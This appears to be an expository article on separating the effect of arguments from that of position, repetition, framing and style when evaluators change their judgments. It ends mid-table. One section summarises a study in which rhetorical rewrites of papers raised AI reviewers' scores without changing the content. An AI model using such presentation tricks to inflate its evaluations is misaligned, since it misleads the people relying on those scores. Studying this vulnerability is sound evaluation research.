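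A smaller check tested whether people give higher scores simply because they know the form. Another 24 researchers rated the same seven ideas in both waves, and their scores rose by 0.13, with an interval from −0.24 to 0.51. This gives no sign of a familiarity effect but can't rule out one as large as the 0.44 in the main study. Overall, the evidence that scores are noisy is stronger than the evidence that they moved in a particular direction. Anyone who picks out the few reviewers whose grades moved most and asks what persuaded them may therefore be trying to explain random changes.

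Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, can make better use of limited data by estimating the quality of each piece of work and the severity of each grader together. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) extends them to let a grader's severity and consistency change during grading. A single severity score per reviewer may still be too crude, since *Reliability of AI Agents* found that a reviewer can be stricter on graded items and more lenient about faults that should fail the whole piece.

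### Separating leniency from discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, provides separate measures of leniency and discrimination. It assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of each summary's quality and approves the summary if that impression is above some cutoff. Sound summaries make a better impression on average than flawed ones, but the impressions overlap, so any cutoff produces some mistakes.

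Let H be the share of sound items that the reviewer approves and F the share of flawed items. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the average impression that sound items make and the average impression that flawed items make. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell them apart. Leniency, c, is the distance of the cutoff from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the reviewer leans towards approval.

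Both kinds of item are necessary, because a reviewer who approves every sound summary may be approving everything. Even with both kinds, counting correct answers can give different scores to people who discriminate equally well. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two people who have to recognise faces they saw earlier. One correctly classifies about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but also claims to have seen half of the new ones, so is right only 74% of the time. Both have a d′ of about 2, and they differ only in how readily they say yes.

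In the reviewer example, suppose the 40 reviewers grade the same anchors at the start and after three months. Their approval of sound summaries rises from 80% to 90%, and their approval of summaries with planted errors rises from 40% to 60%. At the start:

d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095, or about 1.10

c = −½(0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29

After three months:

d′ = 1.282 − 0.253 = 1.03

c = −½(1.282 + 0.253) = −0.77

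| Measure | At the start | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Sound summaries approved (H) | 80% | 90% |
| Flawed summaries approved (F) | 40% | 60% |
| Correct decisions, with equal numbers of each | 70% | 65% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Leniency (c; lower is more lenient) | −0.29 | −0.77 |

The reviewers became more lenient but no better at telling sound summaries from flawed ones. A manager who looked only at the sound summaries would think they had improved, and one who counted correct decisions would think they had got worse at the job. The theory predicts that, given a sound and a flawed summary side by side, they would have picked the sound one about 78% of the time at the start and 77% at the end. If approval of flawed summaries had stayed at 40% while approval of sound ones rose to 90%, d′ would have risen to 1.53, a real gain in discrimination.

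The drop in d′ from 1.10 to 1.03 is too small to count as a decline. Even if each reviewer graded 20 sound and 20 flawed anchors on both occasions, and all the judgments were independent, the change in d′ would have a standard error of about 0.10. Pooling the reviewers could also produce a small drop. Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining people's data only when they are similar in both leniency and discrimination. If half of the reviewers became very lenient and the others did not, the pooled d′ could fall although nobody had become worse at spotting errors. Calculating d′ for each reviewer and then averaging avoids this, but a reviewer who approves every sound anchor has no finite z(H). The most common remedy is to replace a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5) ÷ n and a rate of 0% with 0.5 ÷ n, where n is the number of anchors of that kind. Stanislaw and Todorov note that this may work less well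 than adding 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of anchors, for both sound and flawed anchors.

The formulas also assume that impressions of sound and flawed items follow normal curves with the same spread. If they don't, a change in leniency alone can shift d′. The manager can check for equal spread by asking for a graded rating instead of a yes or no, because every point on the scale then serves as a possible cutoff.

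### Several causes can produce the same shift

The reviewers may have had a good reason to become more lenient. Wixted notes that instructions and incentives can move a person's cutoff. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of juries, where the judge's definition of reasonable doubt affects how willing jurors are to convict but not how well they tell the guilty from the innocent. If the organisation had added a second check after the reviewers' own, approving a flawed summary would do less harm, and a lower cutoff would make sense.

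Signal detection theory can show how large such a change in costs would have to be. The best policy is to approve a summary when the impression it makes is at least β times as likely to come from a sound summary as from a flawed one, where:

β = (share flawed ÷ share sound) × (cost of approving a flawed one ÷ cost of rejecting a sound one)

The reviewers' cutoff corresponds to a β of 0.72 at the start and 0.45 after three months. If sound and flawed summaries are equally common in their ordinary work, the reviewers first acted as though a wrong approval was 0.72 times as bad as a wrong rejection, and later as though it was 0.45 times as bad. Even if they weighed the two errors as before, a rise in the share of sound summaries from 50% to about 61% would justify the same shift. So if the AI system improved over the three months, the reviewers may have adjusted sensibly and applied the new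 cutoff to the anchors too. Fatigue, or an assistant that praised every summary, could have produced the same figures.

A change in discrimination would not identify the cause either. Suppose the assistant repeated "check the sources" without giving a reason, and the reviewers began opening references out of habit. If the planted errors were false citations, the reviewers would happen to catch more of them and d′ would rise, although no argument had persuaded them. Conversely, reviewers persuaded by an excellent argument for checking sources might show no gain if the planted errors were in the arithmetic.

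Grades that look more careful than before don't by themselves show that the evaluator learned something. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some of the same images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers looked at images whose ratings had changed and concluded that the annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, which they interpreted as learning or calibration. They may be right, but an annotator who had picked up a stricter standard from colleagues, without hearing any reason for it, could have given the same ratings. Separating these explanations requires controlling what evaluators hear, for example by randomly assigning some to hear an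 argument and others to hear only its conclusion.

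## Giving the conclusion without the argument

The basic experiment randomly assigns people to four groups. The position-only group learns what other people or an AI system concluded, but not why. The argument-only group reads the reasons without the conclusion. A third group gets both, and a fourth gets neither. Everyone gives a rating before and after. If the position-only group's ratings change, the argument cannot be the cause, because nobody in that group has seen it. The group that gets neither shows how much ratings change anyway, which is needed because the EvalGen study found that people's criteria change as they grade.

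The experiment measures how much of a shift in judgment depends on the argument. It doesn't show whether people were wrong to accept a conclusion without an argument, since the source may have earned their trust, as the fact-checker with the long record had.

### Positions and arguments in group discussion

Psychologists developed this approach while studying group polarization, the tendency of people who lean the same way to hold a more extreme view after discussing it. According to social comparison theory, people shift because they find out where the others stand and don't want to seem less committed. According to persuasive-arguments theory, they shift because most of the arguments they hear favour the side the group already leans toward, and some of those arguments are new to them. Researchers can't test one theory against the other by observing an ordinary discussion, because people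 reveal their positions and their arguments together.

In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, who favoured persuasive-arguments theory, looked for cases in which the two theories predict opposite results. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups split into two camps of similar size on opposite sides of an issue. Social comparison theory predicts that discussion will push the camps further apart, while persuasive-arguments theory predicts that it will bring them closer, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. The camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. This counts against the idea that people simply try to keep up with their own side. It is weaker evidence that arguments caused the change, since a wish to meet the other camp halfway would also narrow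 the gap.

Burnstein and Vinokur claimed in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that arguments alone adequately explain polarization. Their critics Sanders and Baron thought that social comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier. Hale also held, in *Ambiguity as a Mediator of Choice Shift Processes* (1984), that both processes produce shifts, and proposed that the ambiguity of the question affects how they do so. According to Psychology Notes HQ's student guide *Group Polarization vs Groupthink*, which cites Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis, most researchers now agree that the two processes operate together and reinforce each other.

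Repeatedly stating one's own view is a further cause, and it fits neither theory. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. People's attitudes became more extreme when they stated their views repeatedly, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. Asking reviewers to explain their standard several times may therefore strengthen it.

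### When one answer is provably right

Groups often do much better than individuals on problems with a provable answer, because a member who has solved the problem convinces the rest. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) examines whether that member succeeds through the argument or by sounding sure.

In their first experiment, 42 students in Paris each solved three short problems. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. After each problem, the researchers showed the student an earlier participant's answer and justification, printed so that there was no tone of voice, and without phrases such as "it's obvious". Students with a wrong answer saw an argument for the right one in 40 cases, and switched in 18 of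 them. Students with the right answer saw an argument for a wrong one in 35 cases, and never switched.

Every argument came with its answer, so no group in the experiment saw only the answer. People changed their answers mostly in one direction, which partly makes up for this, because a habit of deferring to the other participant would have moved them in both directions. But a student who learns that someone else answered 5 cents can also check that answer and work out the argument without being shown it.

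A later control experiment deals better with both the position and the wording. It used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. Of 50 people who got this wrong, 21 (42%) switched after reading one argument for each answer.

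Trouche and colleagues then asked a different group whether a married person is looking at another married person, which does depend on whether Linda is married. They showed this group the same two arguments, but the argument for yes was sound only for the first question. Only 1 of the 26 people who had correctly said that nobody could tell switched to yes. Although 26 people is a small group, the difference is large, and neither deference nor attractive wording explains it, because both groups read the same words in favour of the same answer.

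More confident people were also no less likely to change their minds when given the argument. Among 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to the original question, 42% of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36% of the less confident half. The difference was not statistically significant.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017), came closer to testing the effect of a position given without its argument. The counterintuitive right answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

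Arguments were less effective on some other problems. Trouche and colleagues also had 151 French schoolchildren, aged about 10 or 11, work on arithmetic problems alone and then in groups. On two of the problems, there were 12 cases in which the child with the right answer was not the most confident member, and the group got it right in 11 of them. On a third problem, the group got it right in only 4 of 7 such cases. The researchers suggest that children who had solved it may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. They cite an earlier study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident member was wrong, and 7 of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

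The reviewers' question has no provable answer, so the manager should not expect arguments to dominate as they did in the Linda problem. Positions may count for more when nobody can prove an argument correct. People making numerical estimates, for example, are known to give more weight to confident opinions.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Studies of AI dialogues about conspiracy theories are closer to the reviewers' situation, because an AI system makes a case that the listener can't fully verify. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, responding to each person's evidence. A control group talked with the same system about an unrelated topic. On a scale from 0 to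 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. A second study found a difference of 12.3 points. The researchers recontacted participants from the first study after two months and found no sign that the belief had returned.

This design compares a group that gets the AI's position, arguments and manner all at once with a group that gets none of them. The effect lasted, but that doesn't show that the arguments caused it, because a change based on misplaced trust may also last.

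People who put more trust in generative AI, or in institutions, changed their views more. That suggests the source mattered, though the estimated effects for people with minimal trust in AI still ranged from about 7 to 14 points. The effects of trust and argument are also hard to separate, because the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, which left little time to check the AI's claims. Even a good argument could therefore persuade only people who believed the facts in it.

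*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, varied the dialogue in eight ways to find out which parts mattered. The effect persisted when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, when the AI was concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the AI tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

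The version without counterevidence is the closest of the eight to a position-only group, since participants still faced an AI that disagreed with them and tried to persuade them. Its failure is good evidence that disagreement and persuasive effort were not enough. If the eight groups were equal in size, about 160 people had this version, so the study could have missed a small effect. The ban on evidence may also have made the AI's argument less convincing than no argument, because someone who argues at length without giving facts may seem to have none. Stating only the AI's conclusion would avoid that problem.

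The other evidence in *Just the facts* points the same way but is weaker. An analysis of the AI's tactics found that only reasoning-based ones explained the change in belief, but it can't fully rule out that other differences between the conversations caused it. Participants who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach, though people may prefer that account of themselves whatever the real cause was.

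*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested whether the effect depends on the messenger being an AI. Its 955 participants discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI model. The researchers described the model to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and varied whether it used a human-like tone. They found no significant differences between the versions. People therefore do not seem to have changed their minds out of special regard for AI, but they may still have deferred to authority, since a human expert also has it. Attributing the same arguments to an ordinary stranger, as Trouche and colleagues did, would better test this possibility.

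*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared a debunking dialogue with an AI to a static list of the known facts. One experiment tested 472 people soon after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and another tested 1,042 people soon after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants suspected a conspiracy. Some had the dialogue, some read the list, and some talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

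The debunking dialogue reduced belief in the person's own theory by 7.0 points more than the unrelated dialogue did in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list did, so the list alone reduced belief by only about one point.

This result seems to conflict with *Just the facts*, where an AI that merely offered facts was effective. One likely explanation is that the AI could answer each person's particular reasons, while the list did not. But a dialogue also differs from a list in ways unrelated to the quality of the arguments. In the Kirk conversations, the AI emphasized the harm that conspiracy theories cause more than it had in conversations about older theories. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on evidence and reasoning and more on urging caution,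 asking questions and recommending credible sources. Unlike caution about thin evidence, the distress a theory causes victims' families has no bearing on whether the theory is true. The extra six points or so could have come from either kind of appeal.

In all four studies, the AI argued against the doubtful belief, so they don't show whether it could have argued people into a conspiracy theory equally well.

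### The reviewers in four groups

The 40 reviewers have spent three months with the assistant, so they can't join a group that has never heard its case. Their manager can instead recruit new reviewers with similar backgrounds and assign them to the four groups at random. The position-only group reads that the assistant recommends giving more weight to sourcing. The argument-only group reads that a reader can check a claim that has a source, but gets no recommendation. The group that gets neither reads an unrelated passage of similar length. All four groups grade the same number of summaries and rate the importance of sourcing before and after.

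Suppose their ratings rise by these averages, in points on the 0-to-100 scale:

| | Without the position | With the position |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the argument** | 2 | 12 |
| **With the argument** | 9 | 20 |

The 2 points in the group that got neither are the movement that happens anyway. The group that got both moved 18 points more than that, and the manager wants to divide those 18 points between the argument and the position. The argument adds 7 points when reviewers don't know the position (9 − 2) and 8 when they do (20 − 12). The position adds 10 points without the argument (12 − 2) and 11 with it (20 − 9). Averaging gives:

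effect of the argument = ½ × (7 + 8) = 7.5

effect of the position = ½ × (10 + 11) = 10.5

The two averages add up to 18 points, so the argument's share is 7.5 ÷ 18, or about 42%. The order in which the manager counts the two causes makes little difference. The argument's share is 7 points (39%) if it is counted first and 8 points (44%) if it is counted second.

The argument had an effect, but the assistant's recommendation alone had a larger one, of 10.5 points. That effect would be reasonable if the new reviewers knew that the assistant had reliably judged what makes a summary trustworthy. Without such a record, they trusted the assistant more than they had reason to.

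The share is less precise than it looks. Suppose that reviewers' movements have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 10 people in each group, the argument's effect of 7.5 points would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 17, so the manager couldn't be sure that the argument had any effect. With 100 in each group, the interval would narrow to about 4.6 to 10.4. The argument's share could still lie anywhere from about 30% to 53%, so the manager couldn't say with confidence whether the argument or the position had the larger effect.

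The result also applies to new reviewers who read the assistant's messages once. The original 40 reviewers heard the recommendation many times and had three months to see whether opening references helped. The repetition could have increased the effect of the position, and their experience with references could have increased the effect of the argument.

### Why the division is only approximate

A reviewer who reads only that sources let people check claims can easily guess what the writer recommends, and may defer to that guess. Some of the 9 points in the argument-only group would then come from deference. If 3 of them did, the argument's true share would be 33% instead of 42%. The manager can ask the argument-only group afterwards what they think the writer concluded. If nearly everyone knows, that group did not see an argument without a position. Mixing in some arguments for clarity or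 brevity would hide the writer's view better, but it would also change the argument under test.

The opposite problem arises when people who hear only a position think of their own reasons for it. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do*, an early study that supported persuasive-arguments theory, found that people admire extreme choices because they suggest that the person making them has persuasive reasons. A reviewer who assumes that the assistant has good reasons may look for them. If 3 of the 12 points in the position-only group came from arguments that reviewers thought of themselves, the share due to arguments would rise to 50%.

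People can also become more extreme just by thinking. By 1975, researchers had found that people's attitudes to something polarized more when they thought about it than when they were distracted. *Thought and Number of Cognitions as Determinants of Attitude Change* (Tesser and Cowan, 1975) tested whether this happens because people think of more things that fit their first attitude. The manager could similarly distract half of the position-only group with an absorbing task between the message and the second rating. If the distracted half moved much less, some of the position's apparent effect probably came from the reviewers' own thinking.

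Such thinking doesn't necessarily mean that arguments caused the shift. A reviewer who hears that the assistant favours brevity might find equally convincing reasons for brevity. In that case, the reasons that come to mind depend on the position the reviewer hears, and the reviewer would have reached the opposite standard if given the opposite recommendation. Giving some reviewers that recommendation would show how much this happens.

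Hearing a position can even change what people think the question means. *Party over policy* describes 1948 experiments in which the psychologist Solomon Asch told students what their peers thought of "politicians". Those told that their peers disliked politicians thought of corrupt officials, while those told that their peers liked them thought of statesmen such as Franklin D. Roosevelt. Similarly, a reviewer who learns that the assistant values "thorough sourcing" may stop picturing a long list of references and start picturing a relevant source for every claim. The rating would then go up even though the reviewer's opinion of long lists and of relevant sources had not changed. Defining thorough sourcing in the rating question, in the same words for all four groups, would reduce this effect.

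Finally, dividing the credit stops making sense when the effects of the argument and the position depend heavily on each other. Suppose the four averages had been 2 with neither, 4 with the position only, 3 with the argument only and 20 with both. The excess would still be 18 points. But the argument would add only 1 point without the position and 16 with it, so its share would be 6% or 89%, depending on which cause the manager counted first. The averaging method gives 47%, which is far from both.

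This could happen if reviewers ignored both an unsigned argument and an unexplained recommendation, but took the argument seriously once they knew it came from the assistant. The conspiracy dialogues may have worked in a similar way, since the AI's arguments depended on facts that people had to take on trust. With results like these, the manager should report all four averages and not quote a share. The useful finding would be that reviewers changed their judgments only when they had both the argument and the assistant's name. The next step would be to find out whether the assistant deserved that trust.

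## Changing the presentation while the argument stays the same

The four-group experiment removes the argument and measures how much of the shift remains. The reverse experiment gives everyone the same argument and changes only its wording, its style, its place in a sequence, or the number of times people hear it. If the groups are made up of similar people and one group's judgments shift more, the presentation caused the difference.

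For example, the reviewers' manager could show new reviewers a fact about thinly sourced summaries. Half would read that a reader can check seven claims in ten, and the other half that a reader can't check three claims in ten. If the second group then rates sourcing as more important, the wording is responsible, because both groups learned the same thing. If the two groups' ratings don't differ, the result is harder to interpret, because the reviewers may have followed the argument, ignored it, or deferred to the writer in both versions.

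### The same outcomes in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked two groups how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people. In the first group, of 152 people, 72% chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The second group, of 155 people, saw the same options described by the number of deaths, and only 22% chose 400 people dying for certain over a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

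If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently had they read the other version. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people avoid risks when they think about gains and accept them when they think about losses. The numbers were identical in both versions, so a judge who relied only on them would have made the same choice both times.

The two versions may not say quite the same thing. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. The manager can avoid this problem by giving everyone both halves of the fact and changing only which half comes first. Some reviewers would read that a reader can check seven claims in ten and can't check the other three, and the rest would read the same two clauses in reverse order. This weaker manipulation will probably produce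 a smaller effect, but the effect will be easier to attribute to presentation.

### Hearing the same claim again

Repetition suits this kind of test because the words don't have to change. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a paper on repeated opinions, describes a 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues. Participants judged the validity of true and false statements in three sessions, each two weeks apart, with some statements repeated in the later sessions and others new. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect and usually explain it by fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

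Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repeating a statement raised its perceived truth by 0.37 standard deviations (interval 0.30 to 0.44). This figure is corrected for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, a real concern in this field because an earlier review had found significant results in 96% of studies. The effect was about as large for false statements as for true ones. It also appeared for statements that nobody can verify, such as opinions, at 0.31 standard deviations, though that figure is based on only 12 estimates. A reviewer's view of how much sourcing should count is more like these unverifiable statements than like the answer to a trivia question.

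An effect of 0.37 is small for one person but could matter for a team. It equals about 5.6 points on the 100-point scale if reviewers' ratings have the standard deviation of 15 points assumed for the four-group experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, the manager would need about 115 new reviewers who hear the argument once and another 115 who hear it several times.

The timing of the ratings also matters. When participants judged whether statements were true at first exposure, the later effect of repetition was 0.10, with an interval that included zero. The effect was 0.42 when they first did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statements were. Ye and colleagues note that the protection from judging truth early seems to fade after about two days. A manager who asks for a rating after every message may therefore suppress the effect being studied, and should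 ask some reviewers only at the end.

In *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, people saw statements 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times before rating their accuracy. Repetition increased belief most at first, but belief was still rising at 16 repetitions. The 40 reviewers spent three months with their assistant and could easily have heard its advice more than 16 times.

#### Does knowledge protect people?

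One might expect repetition to work only when people don't know the answer. Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested this in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) and found that repetition also raised belief in statements that contradicted what participants knew. They compared two models of how this could happen. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F the chance that fluency leads them to answer "true", and G the chance that they answer "true" when guessing. The chance of calling a false statement true is then:

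if people consult knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

if people rely on fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

When someone is certain to retrieve the knowledge (K = 1), the knowledge-first formula gives zero and the fluency-first formula gives F. So the models differ most for statements that people firmly know to be false. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

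*Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes this. It revised the knowledge-first model, partly to account for falsehoods being harder to recognise than truths, and found that the older data no longer favoured either model. A new experiment with 198 people then included wildly implausible statements. Repetition raised belief in those by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths, and the knowledge-first model fitted much better.

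The results of the follow-up, with 126 students, were less clear. Some participants saw a helpful hint before each statement. For example, they read that helicopters need fuel and gliders don't before seeing a claim about which of the two has no engine. The hints made people much more accurate but didn't change the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again fit the data better than its rival, but by the usual test neither fit well. Together, the experiments suggest that firm knowledge weakens the effect of repetition without removing it, and few reviewers have firm knowledge of how much weight sourcing deserves.

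Nearly all of these studies repeat bare statements. An argument is longer, and a second hearing may help people understand it. The manager should therefore test comprehension as well as agreement. If reviewers who heard the argument three times can explain it better than those who heard it once, their judgment may have changed more partly because they understood the argument better.

### Rewriting whole documents

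Changing the style of a whole document without changing its content is much harder than repeating a sentence. Li, Wang and colleagues attempted this in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), using 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The judges were five AI models, so the scores are not evidence about human reviewers, but the method would work with people.

Two LLMs rewrote each paper along six dimensions of style. For each dimension they produced a stronger version and a weaker one, always starting from the same original. The AI judges scored every version without knowing how it had been altered, and the researchers compared each score with the same judge's score for the original. These were the average changes in the overall rating, on a scale that runs up to 10:

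| What the rewrite changed | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results | +0.29 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Assertiveness about novelty | +0.19 | −0.35 | 0.54 |
| Breadth of the claims | +0.14 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Prominence of the contributions | +0.19 | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Formality of the technical language | +0.14 | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Complexity of vocabulary and syntax | +0.02 | +0.01 | 0.01 |

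Rewriting in both directions separates the effect of a style from the effect of being rewritten at all. More formal versions scored 0.14 higher, but plainer versions also scored slightly higher, so formality itself explains only the difference of 0.11. Emphasis on favourable comparisons had the largest effect, changing the chance of a rating of 6 or more by 13 percentage points.

The researchers also found that low scores tended to rise after the papers were rewritten, and high scores tended to fall. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, as happens when exam answers are rescored. A tester who rewrote only the summaries that reviewers had rejected would probably see approvals go up whatever the new style was.

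Half of the reviews used stricter instructions, which told the judge not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The judges became less lenient, with scores falling by 1.36 points on average, but they did not become consistently less sensitive to style. When the versions differed in how they emphasized comparisons, the score gap between the stronger and weaker versions was 0.72 under the strict instructions and 0.46 under the standard ones. Whether people would react the same way is an open question, but a manager shouldn't assume that reviewers will ignore style just because they were told to.

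#### Did the content really stay the same?

Li and colleagues told the rewriting models to preserve the methods, reported values and findings. Software checked that citations, equations, code and similar elements were intact, but nothing checked the meaning of every sentence. The models could reword captions and tables and reinterpret results, and some of the style dimensions border on content. For example, saying that a method works in general is a broader claim than saying it worked in the settings tested. A judge who gives the paper with the narrower claim a lower score for its contribution may be responding to that difference in content.

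The gain also depended on which LLM rewrote the papers. When the team asked for all six stronger styles at once, papers rewritten by one LLM gained 0.38 points on average, while those rewritten by the other gained only 0.03. "The same argument in a more confident style" evidently can describe rewrites that differ enough to affect the score.

The manager can guard against both problems by having several people write the alternative versions, then asking others, who don't know the purpose, to list every claim in each one. If the lists differ, the versions don't make the same argument. The manager can also write a flawed version of the argument and put both the sound and the flawed one into each style. If the clearer style makes reviewers accept the sound argument more often and the flawed one less often, it has helped them reason. If it makes them accept both more often, it has swayed them.

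### When presentation is evidence

Several researchers reject the assumption made so far, that a judge moved by presentation has been moved by something other than reasons. They argue that listeners often get additional information from how a person chooses to say something.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006) that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent wordings can convey information. In one experiment, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, leaving both cups half full. When the experimenter asked for the "half-empty" cup, participants were more likely to hand over the one that had started out full than when the request was for the "half-full" cup. People choose a description partly by comparing the present state with an earlier or expected one, so a listener can infer something about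 that earlier or expected state from the description. A doctor who says that 90% of patients survive an operation may be conveying that this is a good rate, or that the operation is worth having.

Readers can sensibly draw conclusions from a writer's choice of words if that choice depends on the facts. In an experiment, the wording is chosen at random, and participants usually don't know that. One test is to tell some participants, truthfully, that the wording they see was chosen at random. If the wording stops affecting them, they were probably drawing conclusions from the writer's choice. If it still affects them, such conclusions can't justify the remaining effect.

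Neil Levy extends the argument to nudges in *Nudge, Nudge, Wink, Wink* (2019), where he holds that many nudges work by giving people reasons. If an employer enrols its staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, the staff can take the default as a recommendation. Similarly, an assistant that always puts sourcing at the top of its checklist implicitly recommends that reviewers attend to it. Levy is right that this can be a reason, but we need an experiment to find out whether reviewers treat it as one. One test is to have the software shuffle the checklist and to tell reviewers so, which means the order no longer implies a recommendation. Reviewers who treat the top item as advice should then stop giving weight to its position, while those who simply tick whatever comes first will carry on as before.

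Repetition is the most complicated case. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes people's beliefs more accurate, provided that the source is credible but sometimes makes errors. This holds when the source is unlikely to make the same error twice, because repeating a statement is then evidence that it wasn't an error. The model predicts that repetition should have little effect when the source isn't credible. In two experiments, with 4,966 and 2,484 participants, the effect depended largely or entirely on credibility, which supports the prediction. However, Ye and colleagues report that the benefit of labelling a source as unreliable may depend on whether people remember the label when they make their judgment.

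A claim also gains support when several independent sources make it, but people seem less discerning about this. Pillai and Fazio's *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One* reports three experiments with 718 participants in total. Participants read news headlines three times, either in the same words or in different outlets' words, and either from one social media user or from three. Repetition increased belief by about the same amount in every case. If the three users had each learned the story independently, their agreement should have counted for much more than one user's repetition.

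This result is less damning than it looks, because three users who post the same headline have probably all read the same report and so are hardly independent. Participants also had to remember who had posted what among dozens of headlines. Pillai and Fazio cite an earlier study by Connor Desai and colleagues, who presented the evidence together and found that people were more confident when it came from several independent sources than when one source repeated it. People can apparently tell the difference when they see the evidence together. But reviewers who get the same advice from an assistant, a colleague who uses that assistant, and a guideline drafted with its help may not notice that all three have one origin.

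### How much movement a cue warrants

If presentation can be evidence, showing that it changed someone's judgment doesn't show whether the change was reasonable. The tester has to compare how much the judgment changed with how much change the cue justified.

Suppose a judge thinks the two possible answers to a question are equally likely, and an adviser who is right 80% of the time on such questions picks one. By the odds formula for truth-tracking, the judge should multiply the odds of that answer by 4 (80% ÷ 20%), which raises the judge's belief in it from 50% to 80%. This is warranted deference, because the judge has good reason to move to 80% and stop there despite having heard no argument.

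Now suppose the adviser gives the same answer three times, and the judge ends up at 90%. If the adviser has only repeated one judgment, the repetitions add no evidence, and the warranted belief is still 80%. The judge has multiplied the odds by 9, to 9 to 1, when the evidence justified multiplying them by 4.

To say what share of the movement was unwarranted, it helps to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds, so it adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, and the amounts can be divided into shares:

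actual movement = ln 9 = 2.20

warranted movement = ln 4 = 1.39

surplus = 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81, or 37% of the actual movement

The judge overshot by 10 out of 40 percentage points, but that 25% understates the surplus, because the last ten points needed much stronger evidence than the first ten. Going from 80% to 90% multiplies the odds by 2.25, while going from 50% to 60% multiplies them by only 1.5.

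The surplus shows that something beyond the adviser's answer moved the judge. Repetition may have swayed the judge, or the judge may have overrated the adviser from the start or thought of a good argument in the meantime. A second group that hears the answer only once helps to separate these explanations. If its members reach only 80%, the repetition accounts for the surplus. If they also reach 90%, they trust the adviser too much, and repetition isn't the cause. Asking both groups what reasons came to mind would show whether some of them had found an argument of their own.

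### Errors in the benchmark

All of this depends on knowing how strong the cue was as evidence. In the table, the judge always moves from 50% to 90%, and only the facts about the advice change.

| What is true of the advice | Odds should be multiplied by | Warranted belief | Surplus share |
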